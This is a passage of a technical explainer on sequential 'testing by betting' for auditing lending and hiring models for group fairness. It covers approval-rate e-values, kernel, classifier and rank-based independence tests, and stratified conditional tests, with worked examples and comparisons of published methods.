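| 2 | approved | approved | 0 | 0.50 | $1.00 | $1.29 |
| 3 | approved | refused | 1 | 0.50 | $1.50 | $1.67 |
| 4 | refused | approved | −1 | 0.50 | $0.75 | $1.18 |
| 5 | refused | refused | 0 | −0.19 | $0.75 | $1.18 |
| 6 | approved | refused | 1 | −0.19 | $0.61 | $1.53 |
| 7 | approved | refused | 1 | 0.15 | $0.70 | $1.98 |
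| 8 | approved | approved | 0 | 0.38 | $0.70 | $1.98 |
| 9 | refused | approved | −1 | 0.38 | $0.44 | $1.40 |
| 10 | approved | refused | 1 | 0.06 | $0.47 | $1.81 |

The lender favoured the man five times and the woman twice, yet the learning gambler has lost more than half her money. She bet half her wealth on pair 4 based on only one earlier pair, lost it, and then bet on the wrong side. The other gambler now has almost four times as much money. Even if she bet perfectly from here on, she would need about 61 pairs to make up the difference.

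A simpler method is to divide the first dollar among many constant bets and never move money between them. *Sequential Kernelized Independence Testing* does this with 19 bets from 0.05 to 0.95, and its total wealth stays close to that of the best constant bet it was compared with. If the gambler spreads her dollar evenly over every λ from −1 to 1, her total wealth after a pairs that favour men and b that favour women is exactly 2<sup>a+b</sup> a! b!/(a + b + 1)!. In the lending example, she reaches $20 after about 233 pairs, 99 more than the 134 she would need if she knew the best λ in advance.

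*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) compares several learning rules. In its simulations, the online Newton step was competitive, but two simpler rules, aGRAPA and LBOW, were slightly faster to compute. The difference in computing time will matter little to an auditor of lending decisions.

### When men and women don't arrive in pairs

Applicants rarely alternate between men and women, so Chugg and colleagues have the gambler wait until she has at least one new decision from each group, and then bet once on the difference between the two groups' averages. If nine men apply before a woman does, the men's average is the share of those nine whom the lender approved.

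Averaging uses the data from everyone in the larger group, so the gambler needs fewer bets. Suppose exactly nine male applicants arrive for each woman. With λ = 0.5, log wealth grows by 0.040 per bet, so the gambler reaches $20 after about 74 women and 670 men. If she kept only one man in nine, she would need 134 women.

But averaging can waste data when decisions arrive in large batches. Suppose the lender sends 50 decisions about men and 50 about women every night. The difference between the two averages is close to 0.15, and since λ can't exceed 1/2, the gambler's wealth grows by only about 7% a night and she needs about 42 nights to finish. If she goes through each batch one pair at a time, she typically triples her wealth in a night and finishes on the third. The auditor has to fix the order without looking at the decisions, for example by application number. Chugg and colleagues point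 out that an auditor can also reveal a complete dataset to the gambler one result at a time.

Another solution, from Turner, Ly and Grünwald's *Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping* (2021), is to bet on blocks with a set number of people from each group, such as two men and three women if 40% of applicants are men. The auditor leaves a block out of the calculation until it is full. She can change the block sizes as she learns who applies, but she can't close a block early based on the decisions in it.

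All these methods compare whoever happens to arrive. *Sequential Conditional Paired-Sample Testing with Applications to Online Monitoring* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) instead pairs two responses to the same input, such as the outputs of an old and a new version of a model, and so tests a stricter hypothesis than equal averages.

### How long the test takes

The table below extends the lending example to a larger and a smaller gap. The gamblers' figures are for decisions that arrive exactly in their expected proportions, so results from actual audits will vary widely around them.

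| Approval rates | Best λ | Pairs to reach $20 with best λ | Pairs with the dollar spread over all λ | People per group in a planned test with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 40% | 0.56 | 34 | 53 | 42 |
| 60% and 45% | 0.29 | 134 | 233 | 173 |
| 55% and 50% | 0.10 | 1,196 | 2,535 | 1,565 |

A gambler who has to find λ needs more people than a planned test of the right size, but she doesn't need to know that size in advance. Suppose the auditor plans for a gap of 15 points and recruits 173 people per group. If the true gap is 30 points, the gambler could have stopped after about 53 pairs. If it is 5 points, the planned test has only about a 15% chance of finding it, while the gambler can keep betting as more pairs arrive.

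Chugg and colleagues prove that their test eventually rejects whenever the two averages differ, and that the expected number of pairs is at most of order

log(1/(Δ²α)) / Δ².

The Δ² in the denominator affects the length of the audit most. Halving the gap Δ roughly quadruples the length, and the logarithm adds a little more. Reducing α from 0.05 to 0.01 lengthens the audit much less, because α appears only inside the logarithm.

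The proof starts from a guarantee that after t pairs, the learned bets leave the gambler with wealth of at least about (1/t) exp(S²/8t), where S is the sum of the differences so far. If the true gap is Δ, S is close to tΔ, so this bound is about (1/t) exp(tΔ²/8). The exponential eventually outweighs the factor 1/t, which arises because λ has to be learned and is the reason for the extra Δ² inside the logarithm. The rest of the proof shows that S is unlikely to stay far below tΔ for long.

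The bound is useful for its shape but not for planning an audit. With the constants in the proof, it allows about 42,800 pairs for a gap of 15 points. Those constants are also unreliable, because Cutkosky and Orabona drop constant factors when they derive the guarantee on wealth, and Chugg and colleagues treat it as exact. For example, after a first pair with g = 1, the guarantee puts the gambler's wealth at $1.13 or more, but the gambler still has $1 because the first bet is always zero.

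Chugg and colleagues also give a lower bound, taken from Shekhar and Ramdas. The expected number of pairs is at least of order σ² log(1/α)/Δ², where σ² is the average squared difference within a pair. For small bets, ln(1 + λg) is close to λg − λ²g²/2, which averages λΔ − λ²σ²/2. The best λ is then Δ/σ², and the growth per pair is Δ²/(2σ²). Dividing ln(1/α) by this growth gives 2σ² ln(1/α)/Δ², which has the same form as the lower bound. In the lending example σ² is 0.51, and the formula gives 136 pairs, close to the 134 found above. When σ² is not small, the upper and lower bounds differ only by a factor of about log(1/Δ²), so no other way of betting could reduce the expected number of pairs by much more than that factor.

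If the outputs are scores that vary little within each group, σ² is small and the audit is much faster. Shekhar and Ramdas show that growth can then rise from order Δ² to order Δ. In an extreme case, a model gives every man a score of 0.60 and every woman 0.45. A constant bet of 1/2 multiplies wealth by 1.075 with each pair, and the gambler passes $20 at the 42nd.

If the audit budget runs out before the auditor's wealth reaches $20, she can make the single randomised check described earlier, which rejects with probability equal to her wealth divided by 20. For the learning gambler in the ten-pair run, that probability is 2.3%. A lender could reasonably object to a finding that depends on a random number, so the check seems better suited to internal monitoring than to a public accusation.

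### Experiments on credit, census and insurance data

Chugg and colleagues compared betting with permutation tests on three datasets. A permutation test shuffles the group labels many times and counts how often the shuffled data show a gap as large as the real one. They ran this test after every k results. One version used the same α every time, as a careless auditor might. The other used α/2 for the first test, α/4 for the second, α/8 for the third and so on, which keeps the sum of these levels at or below α.

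They measured each gap by equal opportunity. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, supplied the predictions for the credit and census data.

- In the credit data, the outcome was default and the groups were people with and without university-level education. The gap was 0.034.
- In the census data, the outcome was public health insurance and the groups were people with and without eyesight problems. The appendix gives a gap of 0.09. (The main text prints about 1.1, which is impossible for outputs between 0 and 1.)
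- The insurance data were synthetic, based on census information. A logistic regression gave men an average predicted risk of 0.235 and women 0.174.

False alarms were measured on a "fair" version of each model, made by adding the gap between the two groups to the predictions for the lower-scoring group. For the credit and census comparisons, each test was repeated 300 times at values of α from 0.01 to 0.1.

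Betting kept its false alarm rate within α and almost always rejected the unfair model sooner than a permutation test with the same false alarm rate. The uncorrected permutation test was faster in a few cases, but only where it also rejected the fair model more than half the time. The corrected version had fewer false alarms but was slower. On the insurance data, betting outperformed the corrected version even when betting's own sample over-represented some regions.

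These results are good evidence against repeated testing without a correction, but weaker evidence that betting is the best sequential test, because the corrected version it was compared with was easy to beat. That version halves α each time, so its threshold is about 0.00005 by the tenth test. The threshold would be 0.00045 under the series α/(k(k + 1)) and 0.0106 under Pocock's rule for ten looks at accumulating data. Chugg and colleagues deliberately left out other sequential methods and referred readers to Shekhar and Ramdas for those comparisons.

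The "fair" models also put the permutation test at a disadvantage. Its guarantee holds only if the two groups have identical distributions of scores, but adding a constant to one group's scores equalises only the averages. Still, an auditor who cares about averages would want a test that tolerates other differences between the distributions, as the betting test does.

### Exact e-values for two approval rates

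For yes-or-no decisions, Turner and colleagues construct an e-value from approval rates. For example, in a block of one man and one woman, the gambler might guess a rate of 60% for men and 45% for women. She divides the probability of the two decisions under her guess by their probability under a common rate of 52.5%, halfway between the two. The man's decision contributes a factor of 0.60/0.525 if the lender approves him and 0.40/0.475 if it refuses him. The woman's contributes 0.45/0.525 if it approves her and 0.55/0.475 if it refuses her.

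This is valid whatever the true common rate is, even if it is far from 52.5%. The man's and woman's multipliers for an approval add up to 2, and so do their multipliers for a refusal. If both groups have the same true approval rate, their average multipliers are therefore 1 + d and 1 − d for some number d. The decisions are independent, so the average of the product is 1 − d², which is never more than 1.

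Turner and colleagues prove that no other e-value for such a block gives faster average growth of log wealth if the guess is right. The improvement over betting on the difference is tiny here, with growth rising from 0.0224 to 0.0226 per pair and the expected path reaching $20 after 132 pairs instead of 134. An auditor already running the simpler test has little reason to replace it for a gap like this one.

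The gambler still has to learn the rates. Turner and colleagues estimate each group's rate from earlier blocks, after adding 0.18 imaginary approvals and 0.18 imaginary refusals to the group's counts. They chose 0.18 because it performed well in the worst case. Early bets are as erratic as with the online Newton step. After the first pair in the ten-pair run, the estimated rates are 87% for men and 13% for women. The lender then approves both people in the second pair, and wealth falls to $0.46.

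In simulations with 80% power, the sequential test stopped on average after about as many people as Fisher's exact test, a standard fixed-sample test for two proportions, would have required. An auditor who wants that power must be prepared to collect data on more people than this if the evidence builds slowly. When the test was set up with the correct size of the gap, the average sample was considerably smaller. A guess far below the real gap made the test slower.

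The choice of method matters more when one of the outcomes is rare. Turner and colleagues re-examined SWEPIS, a Swedish trial that compared inducing labour at 41 and at 42 weeks. The organisers stopped it early after six stillbirths among 1,379 women in the 42-week group and none among 1,381 in the other. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.015, but it falsely assumes that the organisers had planned those sample sizes. Turner and colleagues report that their e-values would have justified stopping after the same number of events. The online Newton step would not have justified stopping at α = 0.05. It bets nothing on the first event and at most half its wealth on each of the next five, so it ends with at most 1.5<sup>5</sup>, or $7.59. An auditor of rare decisions, such as account closures or fraud alerts, would face the same problem.

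Betting on the difference is more general because it also works with scores, and bad guesses may hurt it less. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) compared the two methods for estimating a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions. The growth-optimal e-values performed best when the true chance of a correct answer to each question was known. The paper's analysis suggests that when these chances must be predicted, prediction errors hurt the growth-optimal method more than they hurt betting.

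### The observed gap at an early stop

When an audit stops early, the gap in its data is usually larger than the true gap. The gambler reaches $20 quickly only if the first applicants happen to show an unusually large gap, and the auditor then stops before later applicants can shrink it.

The lending example, where the true gap is 15 points, shows how large the error is for the gambler who always bets 0.29. If about half the pairs differ, as expected, an audit that stops after 50 pairs must show a gap of about 27 points, because a smaller gap would not have produced $20 by then. A stop after 100 pairs implies a gap of about 17 points, and a stop after 250 pairs implies only about 12, which is below the true gap. Early stops overestimate the gap by more than late stops underestimate it, so the errors don't cancel out. By a rough calculation, the average over many audits is close to 20 points.

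The false alarm guarantee says nothing about the size of a real gap, and an ordinary confidence interval assumes a planned sample size.

The auditor should report a confidence sequence for the gap instead. Each candidate gap δ has its own game, in which the gambler bets on g − δ, which averages zero if δ is the true gap. *Exact Anytime-valid Confidence Intervals for Contingency Tables and Beyond* (2022) develops such intervals for comparing two proportions.

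Suppose the audit stops after 50 pairs, of which 20 favoured the man, 6 favoured the woman and 24 treated both alike. The observed gap is 28 points, and the gambler's wealth has just risen from $16.59 to $21.47. An ordinary 90% interval for the gap runs from about 13 to 43 points. If the gambler stakes 0.29 in every game, betting upwards to rule out small gaps and downwards to rule out large ones, a 90% confidence sequence runs from about half a point to 55 points. Its lower end is always close to zero when the audit stops, because the auditor stops as soon as the interval excludes zero. She has strong evidence that the lender favours men but very little information about the size of the gap.

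If the size of the gap matters, for example to decide on compensation, she needs more data. She can keep the audit running after the rejection, which still stands, and let the confidence sequence narrow. Or she can draw a new sample of a size fixed in advance and estimate the gap from that sample alone. The ordinary estimate then has no bias from early stopping, and with 500 men and 500 women its 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points.

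## How is dependence tested when averages do not reveal it?

Suppose a lender's model scores half the men at 0.4 and the other half at 0.6, and half the women at 0.2 and the other half at 0.8. Both groups average 0.5, so a gambler who bets on the difference between a man's score and a woman's can't expect to make money. But with a cut-off of 0.7, the lender approves half the women and none of the men, and if it later lowers the cut-off to 0.3, it approves all the men and still only half the women.

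An auditor who knows the cut-off can turn each score into a decision and compare approval rates. She needs a test of independence between sex and score if the lender hasn't settled on a cut-off, might change it, or also uses the scores for other purposes, such as setting interest rates. Her finding then applies to the scores, but not necessarily to the decisions. For example, with a cut-off of 0.5, this lender would approve half of each group and satisfy statistical parity even if its scores depend on sex.

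Comparing two averages also fails when there are more than two possible decisions. A lender that can approve, refuse or ask for a manual review might approve men and women equally often, but refuse women in cases where it sends men to manual review. A continuous attribute such as age has no natural groups to compare. The auditor could split applicants at age 40, but a lender that prefers the middle-aged to both the young and the old might approve the same share on each side.

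### Swapping attributes

The test in *Sequential Kernelized Independence Testing* takes two applicants at a time, with attributes a and a′ and scores y and y′. The auditor swaps the attributes to create two invented applicants, (a′, y) and (a, y′). If attribute and score are independent, and the real applicants are random draws from one population, the invented applicants follow the same distribution as the real ones, so no function can give the real applicants higher values on average.

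The gambler bets that such a function exists. From earlier applicants she learns a function g that tends to be high for real people and low for invented ones. Her payoff from the next two applicants is

f = ½ [g(a, y) + g(a′, y′) − g(a′, y) − g(a, y′)],

and she multiplies her wealth by 1 + λf. Under independence, f averages zero for any g, as long as she fixed g and λ before seeing the two applicants.

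The paper's general payoff formula adds the last term when it should subtract it, which makes the game unfair and breaks the false alarm guarantee. The paper's rule for choosing λ, an online Newton step that allows only positive bets, repeats the sign error described earlier.

### Learning the function with kernels

A kernel is a function that rates the similarity of two values, here from 0 to 1. A common choice for ages is the Gaussian kernel, k(a, a′) = exp(−(a − a′)²/(2s²)), where the bandwidth s controls how quickly similarity falls as the age gap grows. With s = 10 years, the similarity is 0.61 between ages 40 and 50 and 0.01 between ages 40 and 70. For sex, k can be 1 for two people of the same sex and 0 otherwise. A second kernel, l, compares scores.

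To judge whether a person with attribute a and score y looks real, the gambler measures how common such people were among earlier applicants, and subtracts how common they would be if attribute and score were unrelated:

h(a, y) = mean of k(a<sub>i</sub>, a) l(y<sub>i</sub>, y) − [mean of k(a<sub>i</sub>, a)] × [mean of l(y<sub>i</sub>, y)].

The means are taken over all earlier applicants i. She then divides h by its norm (overall size) to get g, so that the payoff stays between −1 and 1.

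The square of that norm estimates the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC, a standard measure of dependence. Roughly, HSIC is large when people with similar attributes also tend to have similar scores. For three random applicants (A, Y), (A′, Y′) and (A″, Y″),

HSIC = E[k(A, A′) l(Y, Y′)] + E[k(A, A′)] E[l(Y, Y′)] − 2 E[k(A, A′) l(Y, Y″)].

With Gaussian kernels, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) is zero exactly when the attribute and the score are independent. Its square root is the gambler's average payoff once she has learned the best g.

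In the lending example, suppose earlier applicants were spread evenly over the four combinations of sex and score, and the kernel for scores has a bandwidth of 0.2. The learned function g then has these values.

| | Score 0.4 or 0.6 | Score 0.2 or 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 0.406 | −0.126 |
| Woman | −0.406 | 0.126 |

The next two applicants are a man who scores 0.4 and a woman who scores 0.8. Their values add up to 0.406 + 0.126 = 0.532. After the swap, the woman has 0.4 and the man has 0.8, and their values add up to −0.532. The payoff is half the difference between the two sums, 0.532, so a bet of λ = 0.5 turns $1 into $1.27. Every pair of a man and a woman has this payoff, and the gambler passes $20 at the 13th such pair.

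When both applicants are of the same sex, the swap changes nothing, so the payoff is zero. If half the applicants are women, only about half of random pairs are mixed, and the gambler needs about 26 pairs. With just two groups, the auditor can avoid same-sex pairs by always pairing a man with a woman. The kernel test of Shekhar and Ramdas pairs applicants this way and uses a learned function of the score alone. The gambler bets that the function is higher for the man's score than for the woman's, and in this example she needs 13 pairs.

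The bandwidth matters a lot. With a bandwidth of 1, all four scores look nearly alike and the payoff from a mixed pair falls to 0.047, so the gambler needs 129 mixed pairs. A common rule of thumb sets the bandwidth from the typical distance between early observations. This rule is safe here as long as the gambler sets the bandwidth before she bets.

### How fast wealth grows

*Sequential Kernelized Independence Testing* proves that if attribute and score are dependent, the gambler's wealth eventually grows exponentially. Let m be the average payoff under the best g, which equals √HSIC, and let v be the average squared payoff. In the long run, log wealth grows per pair of applicants by at least

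(m/4) × min(m/v, 1).

In the lending example, m is 0.266 and v is 0.142, so the guaranteed growth is 0.067 per pair, enough to reach $20 in about 45 pairs. A gambler who already knows g and always bets 0.5 grows her wealth at 0.118 per pair. The paper also shows that no gambler who bets at most 0.5 can exceed m/2, which is 0.133 here, so having to learn g and λ from the data reduces growth by at most a factor of two in this case. When payoffs vary more, the factor can be a little over five.

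The theorem describes only the long run, so it doesn't bound the expected length of an audit. The early pairs, when g is still poor, can make up much of a short audit.

### Comparison with repeated batch tests

An auditor could instead repeat an ordinary permutation test based on HSIC and correct for the number of tests. In the paper's simulations, which used a linear relationship of varying strength, the betting test had more power than this approach. The permutation test was repeated after every 10 or every 100 observations, with the threshold α/(n(n + 1)) for the nth test.

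The comparison is unfair to the batch test, though. The batch test used 2,500 shuffles, so its p-value could never be lower than 1/2,501, or about 0.0004. At α = 0.05, the rejection threshold is below this from the 11th look onward, so the batch test can no longer reject, no matter how strong the dependence is. With a look after every 10 observations, it can reject only within the first 100.

When the sample size was fixed at 500, the batch test had more power than betting, as expected. A gambler with a complete dataset can recover some of the lost power by playing through the data in many random orders and averaging her final wealth. The average is still an e-value. In the simulations, averaging increased power when the dependence was moderate and slightly reduced it when the dependence was very weak or very strong.

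### A classifier in place of a kernel

Choosing a good kernel is hard for complicated outputs such as images, so *Sequential Predictive Two-Sample and Independence Testing* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2023) trains a classifier to tell real pairs of values from swapped ones. The classifier outputs a number from −1 (certainly swapped) to 1 (certainly real). The payoff has the same four terms as before, multiplied by ¼ instead of ½ to keep it between −1 and 1. After each bet, the gambler adds the two real and two swapped pairs to the training data and updates the classifier. She can also switch to another type of classifier during the audit.

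In the lending example, men who score 0.4 are twice as common among real people as among swapped ones. The best classifier therefore gives them a two-in-three chance of being real, which is 1/3 on its scale. Men who score 0.8 arise only from swapping, so the classifier gives them −1. A mixed pair then has a payoff of ¼ × (1/3 + 1/3 + 1 + 1) = 2/3, and with λ = 0.5 it takes 11 such pairs to reach $20.

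The false alarm guarantee holds for any classifier, but the gambler is only sure to detect dependence eventually if her classifier does better than chance on average in the long run. Some earlier classifier-based tests in effect stake all her wealth every time, so she loses everything if the classifier is ever completely certain and wrong. Podkopaev and Ramdas instead adjust λ according to how well the classifier has done. In their simulation with two bell curves, staking everything worked better with the best possible classifier, but adjusting λ worked better when the classifier had to learn.

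Whether a kernel test or a classifier detects dependence better varies with the data. The kernel test did better on two coordinates of a random point on a sphere, where the dependence is spread smoothly, while classifiers did better on a wavy pattern with many small peaks. On pairs of handwritten digits, where the question was whether both images showed the same digit, the kernel test needed twice as much data as a small neural network to reach full power. A lender's score is a single number, so the network's advantage with images may not carry over to lending.

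### Ranks instead of raw values

In the kernel and classifier tests, the gambler waits for two applicants before each bet. Henzi and Law (2024), in *A Rank-Based Sequential Test of Independence*, show why some such restriction is necessary. If she bets on one applicant at a time and her wealth is a supermartingale whenever attribute and score are independent, her wealth can never increase. Suppose she would gain money if the next applicant were 40 years old with a score of 0.6. Age and score can be independent in a population where nearly everyone is 40 and scores 0.6, and there she would win almost every time even though the null hypothesis is true.

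The test avoids this problem by hiding the raw values and showing the gambler only ranks. When applicant n arrives, she sees how the applicant's age ranks among the first n ages and how the score ranks among the first n scores. After some random smoothing, the two ranks give each applicant a point in a unit square. If age and score are independent and the applicants are a random sample, the points are spread uniformly over the square.

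The auditor divides the square into d × d equal cells, and the gambler bets that points will keep landing in the cells that have been most popular. If b of the earlier n − 1 points fell in the cell where the new one lands, she multiplies her wealth by

d² (b + 1)/(n − 1 + d²).

Suppose d = 2 and 96 applicants have arrived. The young-and-low-scoring and old-and-high-scoring cells have 30 each, and the other two have 18 each. The next applicant multiplies the auditor's wealth by 4 × 31/100 = 1.24 if they fall in a cell with 30, and by 4 × 19/100 = 0.76 if they fall in a cell with 18.

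A coarse grid can miss dependence entirely. In one of Henzi and Law's simulations, the points form a noisy circle, which gives essentially no evidence of dependence on a 2 × 2 grid but plenty on an 8 × 8 grid. Henzi and Law therefore combine grids with 2, 4, 8 and 16 divisions per side, and prove that the expected length of the test is finite whenever one of the grids can reveal the dependence.

In simulations, this test usually needed fewer observations than the kernel test when there was little noise. In the noisiest circular example it needed more, reaching full power after about 6,500 observations, compared with 4,500 for the kernel test. It also requires less computation, because its total computation grows only slightly faster than the number of applicants, while the kernel test's grows with the square of that number. But it can only test dependence between two single-number variables,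 such as age and score, and it works best when their values are continuous.

Under independence, ranks behave the same way whatever the distribution of ages and scores, so Henzi and Law could simulate how high wealth climbs by chance. An auditor who will stop by 512 applicants can reject independence when wealth reaches $16.90 instead of $20, and one who will stop by 128 can reject at $9.17. With the limit of 512, the sequential test detected a moderately noisy circle every time and used 144 observations on average. A fixed-sample test based on similar grids detected it 72% of the time with 128 observations and every time with 256. For the noisiest circle, the fixed-sample test had 29% power at 512 observations, while the sequential test had 17%.

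The gambler's wealth in this game is an e-value only if the auditor decides when to stop from the ranks alone. If she stops at $5 because the raw scores look alarming, she can't safely multiply that $5 by the result of a later audit. It is still valid to reject the null hypothesis whenever wealth reaches 1/α.

### Choosing the bet by leaving one pair out

Most rules for choosing λ use the results of past bets. But the gambler made her early bets with a poor g, so those results are a weak guide to how well the present g will do. Xu and colleagues propose a rule based on the present g. For each earlier pair of applicants, the gambler relearns g without that pair and calculates the payoff V<sub>i</sub> it would have earned on that pair. She then chooses the λ that maximises the average of log(1 + λV<sub>i</sub>). She leaves each pair out because testing g on data used to learn it would overstate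 its performance.

Suppose the first ten payoffs were −0.3 each, while g was bad, and the next ten were 0.4 each. The best constant bet on these 20 payoffs is 0.42. If the current g would have earned about 0.4 on all 20 pairs, the leave-one-out rule sets the bet to the maximum allowed.

The new λ depends only on past data, so the false alarm guarantee still holds. The reasoning behind the rule assumes that applicants are independent draws from an unchanging population, since old pairs are a good guide to the next one only under that assumption.

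Xu and colleagues tested the betting rule with the kernel independence test on a wavy pattern, an X-shaped cloud of points and the simulated activity of a rat's neurons. Across 1,000 runs of each problem, it had more power than three standard rules, including the online Newton step, even though the researchers had chosen kernel bandwidths that suited the online Newton step. Because early bets can be too aggressive, they also developed a version that limits them. In their two-sample experiments, this version did as well as or better than every alternative they tested. In the same experiments, recomputing g from all the data, rather than adjusting it slightly after each pair, made a bigger difference than the choice of betting rule.

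### What generality costs

For yes-or-no decisions and two groups, a general test is unnecessary and slower than the test of approval rates. If both kernels are 1 for equal values and 0 otherwise, the swap payoff is 1 or −1 when a man and a woman receive different decisions, and 0 in every other case. Once the gambler has learned which group the lender favours, this is the same bet as in the test of approval rates, except that she also draws same-sex pairs, from which she gains nothing. With approval rates of 60% and 45% and equal numbers of men and women, she needs about 268 random pairs instead of 134 man-woman pairs. If only a tenth of applicants are women, she needs about 744 random pairs.

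The results are also harder to interpret. A lender or a court can discuss a gap in approval rates in percentage points, but an HSIC of 0.07 means little on its own and changes with the kernel. The auditor can look at the learned function or the crowded cells of the rank test to see which people have unusually high or low scores. She should treat these patterns as descriptive, because the guarantee covers only the rejection of independence.

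The experiments on these tests also mostly used data unlike a fairness audit's. The kernel test's real data were city temperatures and handwritten digits, and the classifier test's were digits and photographs of facial expressions. Henzi and Law used simulations, and Xu and colleagues used simulated neurons for their most realistic independence problem. Of the betting tests covered so far, only the comparison of averages by Chugg and colleagues has been tested on credit, census and insurance data. The false alarm guarantees carry over to lending if their assumptions hold, but the number of applicants an audit would need can't be inferred from results on digits or temperatures.

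An auditor who suspects a difference in averages but wants protection against other kinds of dependence can test for both at once. She can pair each man with a woman, bet 50 cents on the difference in averages and 50 cents on the kernel test of Shekhar and Ramdas, and reject independence when the total reaches $20. At worst, one bet has to reach $20 on its own, multiplying its stake by 40 instead of 20. With approval rates of 60% and 45% and the best λ, that adds about 31 pairs to the 134 she would need if she bet the whole dollar on the difference in averages.

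## Can the test allow for qualifications, true outcomes and other legitimate factors?

Suppose an employer uses a model to screen applications for two roles. The employer accepts 80% of applicants for role A and 30% of applicants for role B, whichever group they belong to. In group 0, 80% of people apply for role A and 20% for role B, while in group 1 the proportions are reversed. Overall, it accepts 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70% of group 0 and 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30% = 40% of group 1.

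A gambler who ignores roles and bets on the difference between a group 0 decision and a group 1 decision reaches $20 after about 34 pairs with the best λ. She is right to reject statistical parity, because the employer violates it by 30 points. If she instead pairs people who applied for the same role, the game is fair, because the employer meets conditional statistical parity given role. In role A, 16% of pairs favour group 0 and 16% favour group 1, and in role B the figure is 21% each way, so she has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The whole 30-point gap arises because the groups apply for different roles. The share applying for role A differs by 60 points between the groups, and the acceptance rates of the two roles differ by 50 points, which multiply to give 30 points.

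Testing within each role can also reveal a gap that doesn't appear in the overall rates. Suppose 80% of group 0 applies for role B and 80% of group 1 applies for role A, with the rest of each group applying for the other role. A second employer accepts 80% of group 0 and 45% of group 1 in role A, and 30% and 20% in role B. It accepts 40% of each group overall, so it satisfies statistical parity even though it favours group 0 in both roles.

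### Betting within strata

Statisticians call people who share the same values of the chosen factors a stratum. *Safe Sequential Testing and Effect Estimation in Stratified Count Data* (Turner and Grünwald, 2023) extends the e-values for two approval rates to several strata. The auditor keeps a separate queue for each role, and the gambler bets whenever a queue holds a new applicant from each group. The method allows acceptance rates to differ between roles and makes no assumption about which group or role arrives when, so a surge of group 1 applicants for role B doesn't affect the false alarm rate.

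The simplest way to combine the roles is to multiply their results, so the gambler carries all her money from one role's pair to the next. This works well if most roles have a gap. If only a few do, she loses money in the others trying to learn bets that can't pay. She can instead risk only a share of her money on each role. Turner and Grünwald shift those shares towards the roles that have earned the most. They also try switching, where the gambler puts everything on the most profitable role after a set number of pairs. All of these methods are valid because the shares depend only on past results.

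In their simulation, with three strata and up to 40 pairs in each, every stratified method had more power than a test that ignored strata. The true gaps were 5, 40 and −60 points, which average −5, so the unstratified test had only a small overall gap to detect.

Splitting the money among roles increases the number of pairs needed, but by much less than the number of roles. Suppose the employer has a gap only in role B, where it accepts 30% of group 0 and 15% of group 1. A gambler who bets her whole dollar there with the best λ needs about 93 pairs. If she puts 50 cents on each of two roles and the money on the other role neither grows nor shrinks, she needs 114. With 100 roles and one cent on each, she needs 234. But all those pairs have to come from role B, so the wait depends on how quickly applicants from the scarcer group arrive there.

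Small strata cause a worse problem if the gambler learns each role's bet from scratch. Suppose the employer accepts 60% of group 0 and 45% of group 1 in every role, and each role yields exactly two pairs with different decisions. If she spreads her wealth evenly over all λ at the start of each role, two results in the same direction multiply her wealth by 1.33, and two in opposite directions multiply it by 0.67. Her wealth typically shrinks by about 3% per role, so she is unlikely to detect the gap, however many roles she audits. If she instead learns one λ from all the roles together, she does about as well as in a test without strata. Turner and Grünwald call this sharing cross-talk. It is valid even if the roles have nothing in common, but a shared λ will miss gaps that run in opposite directions.

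Sharing a bet doesn't help when an applicant has no match from the other group in the same stratum. Ten yes-or-no factors make 1,024 strata. With 1,000 people from each group, each equally likely to fall into any stratum, the auditor can form only about 470 pairs.

Reporting a separate finding for each role takes much more data than reporting only the average gap within roles. Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, calculated that when two systems are compared over J equally common kinds of task, keeping a confidence sequence for each kind, all valid at once, and adding them up takes at least about J times as much data as keeping one confidence sequence for the average difference. An auditor of ten similar roles who only needs to know whether there is an average gap within roles can therefore use roughly nine-tenths less data by tracking only that average.

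### When no two applicants are alike

Strata fail when a factor is continuous, such as income or an exact test score, because no two applicants have the same value. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that no general test can replace stratification. If a test's false alarm rate is at most α for every continuous distribution in which the decision and the attribute are independent given the other factors, its power is at most α against every continuous distribution in which they are dependent given those factors. An auditor would do at least as well by ignoring the data and rejecting at random with probability α. The result holds at every sample size, even if all the variables are bounded.

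*Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (He and Sutherland, 2026) gives the intuition that dependence can hide in the last digits of a factor. Suppose a lender favours men over women with the same income, and a test often detects this. Suppose a second population has the same data, except that the tenth decimal place of income is odd for men and even for women. Exact income now reveals sex, so knowing a person's sex adds nothing to a prediction of the lender's decision, and conditional independence holds. Unless the test examines that digit, it can't tell the two populations apart, so it often rejects conditional independence in the second one too, which is a false alarm. A test that does examine the tenth decimal place has the same problem if the pattern is in the eleventh.

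Unlimited data don't help either. *Distribution-uniform anytime-valid sequential inference* (Waudby-Smith, Kennedy and Ramdas, 2023) extends the result to anytime-valid tests, including those that wait for as many observations as the auditor likes before first checking the results.

An auditor can reasonably exclude populations in which the tenth decimal of income reveals sex, but only by assumption. The simplest assumption is that a few strata are enough. Shah and Peters note that their theorem doesn't apply to a factor with only two possible values, because the auditor can test each value separately. If she creates the strata by cutting income into bands, she has to assume that income differences within a band don't matter. Suppose a lender approves everyone who earns more than $45,000, and within the band from $40,000 to $50,000, 60% of men and 40% of women earn more than $45,000. Although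 the lender looks only at income, a gambler who treats the band as one stratum reaches $20 after about 76 pairs.

### Guessing the attribute from the other factors

A second assumption, called model-X, is that the auditor knows the distribution of the protected attribute given the other factors. In the two-role example, if equal numbers of both groups apply overall, this means knowing that 80% of applicants for role A belong to group 0. *Model-X Sequential Testing for Conditional Independence via Testing by Betting* (Shaer, Maman and Romano, 2022) uses this knowledge to build a sequential test, whose betting fraction is written here as λ.

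1. The auditor takes the next applicant's group, role and decision.
2. She draws a dummy group at random, looking only at the role. For role A, the dummy is group 0 with probability 0.8.
3. A model trained on earlier applicants predicts the decision twice, once from the real group and once from the dummy.
4. The score W is 1 if the real group gives the smaller prediction error, −1 if the dummy does, and 0 if they tie.
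5. The gambler's wealth is multiplied by 1 + λW, and the auditor rejects if it has reached 1/α.
6. Otherwise she updates the prediction model with this applicant and moves on.

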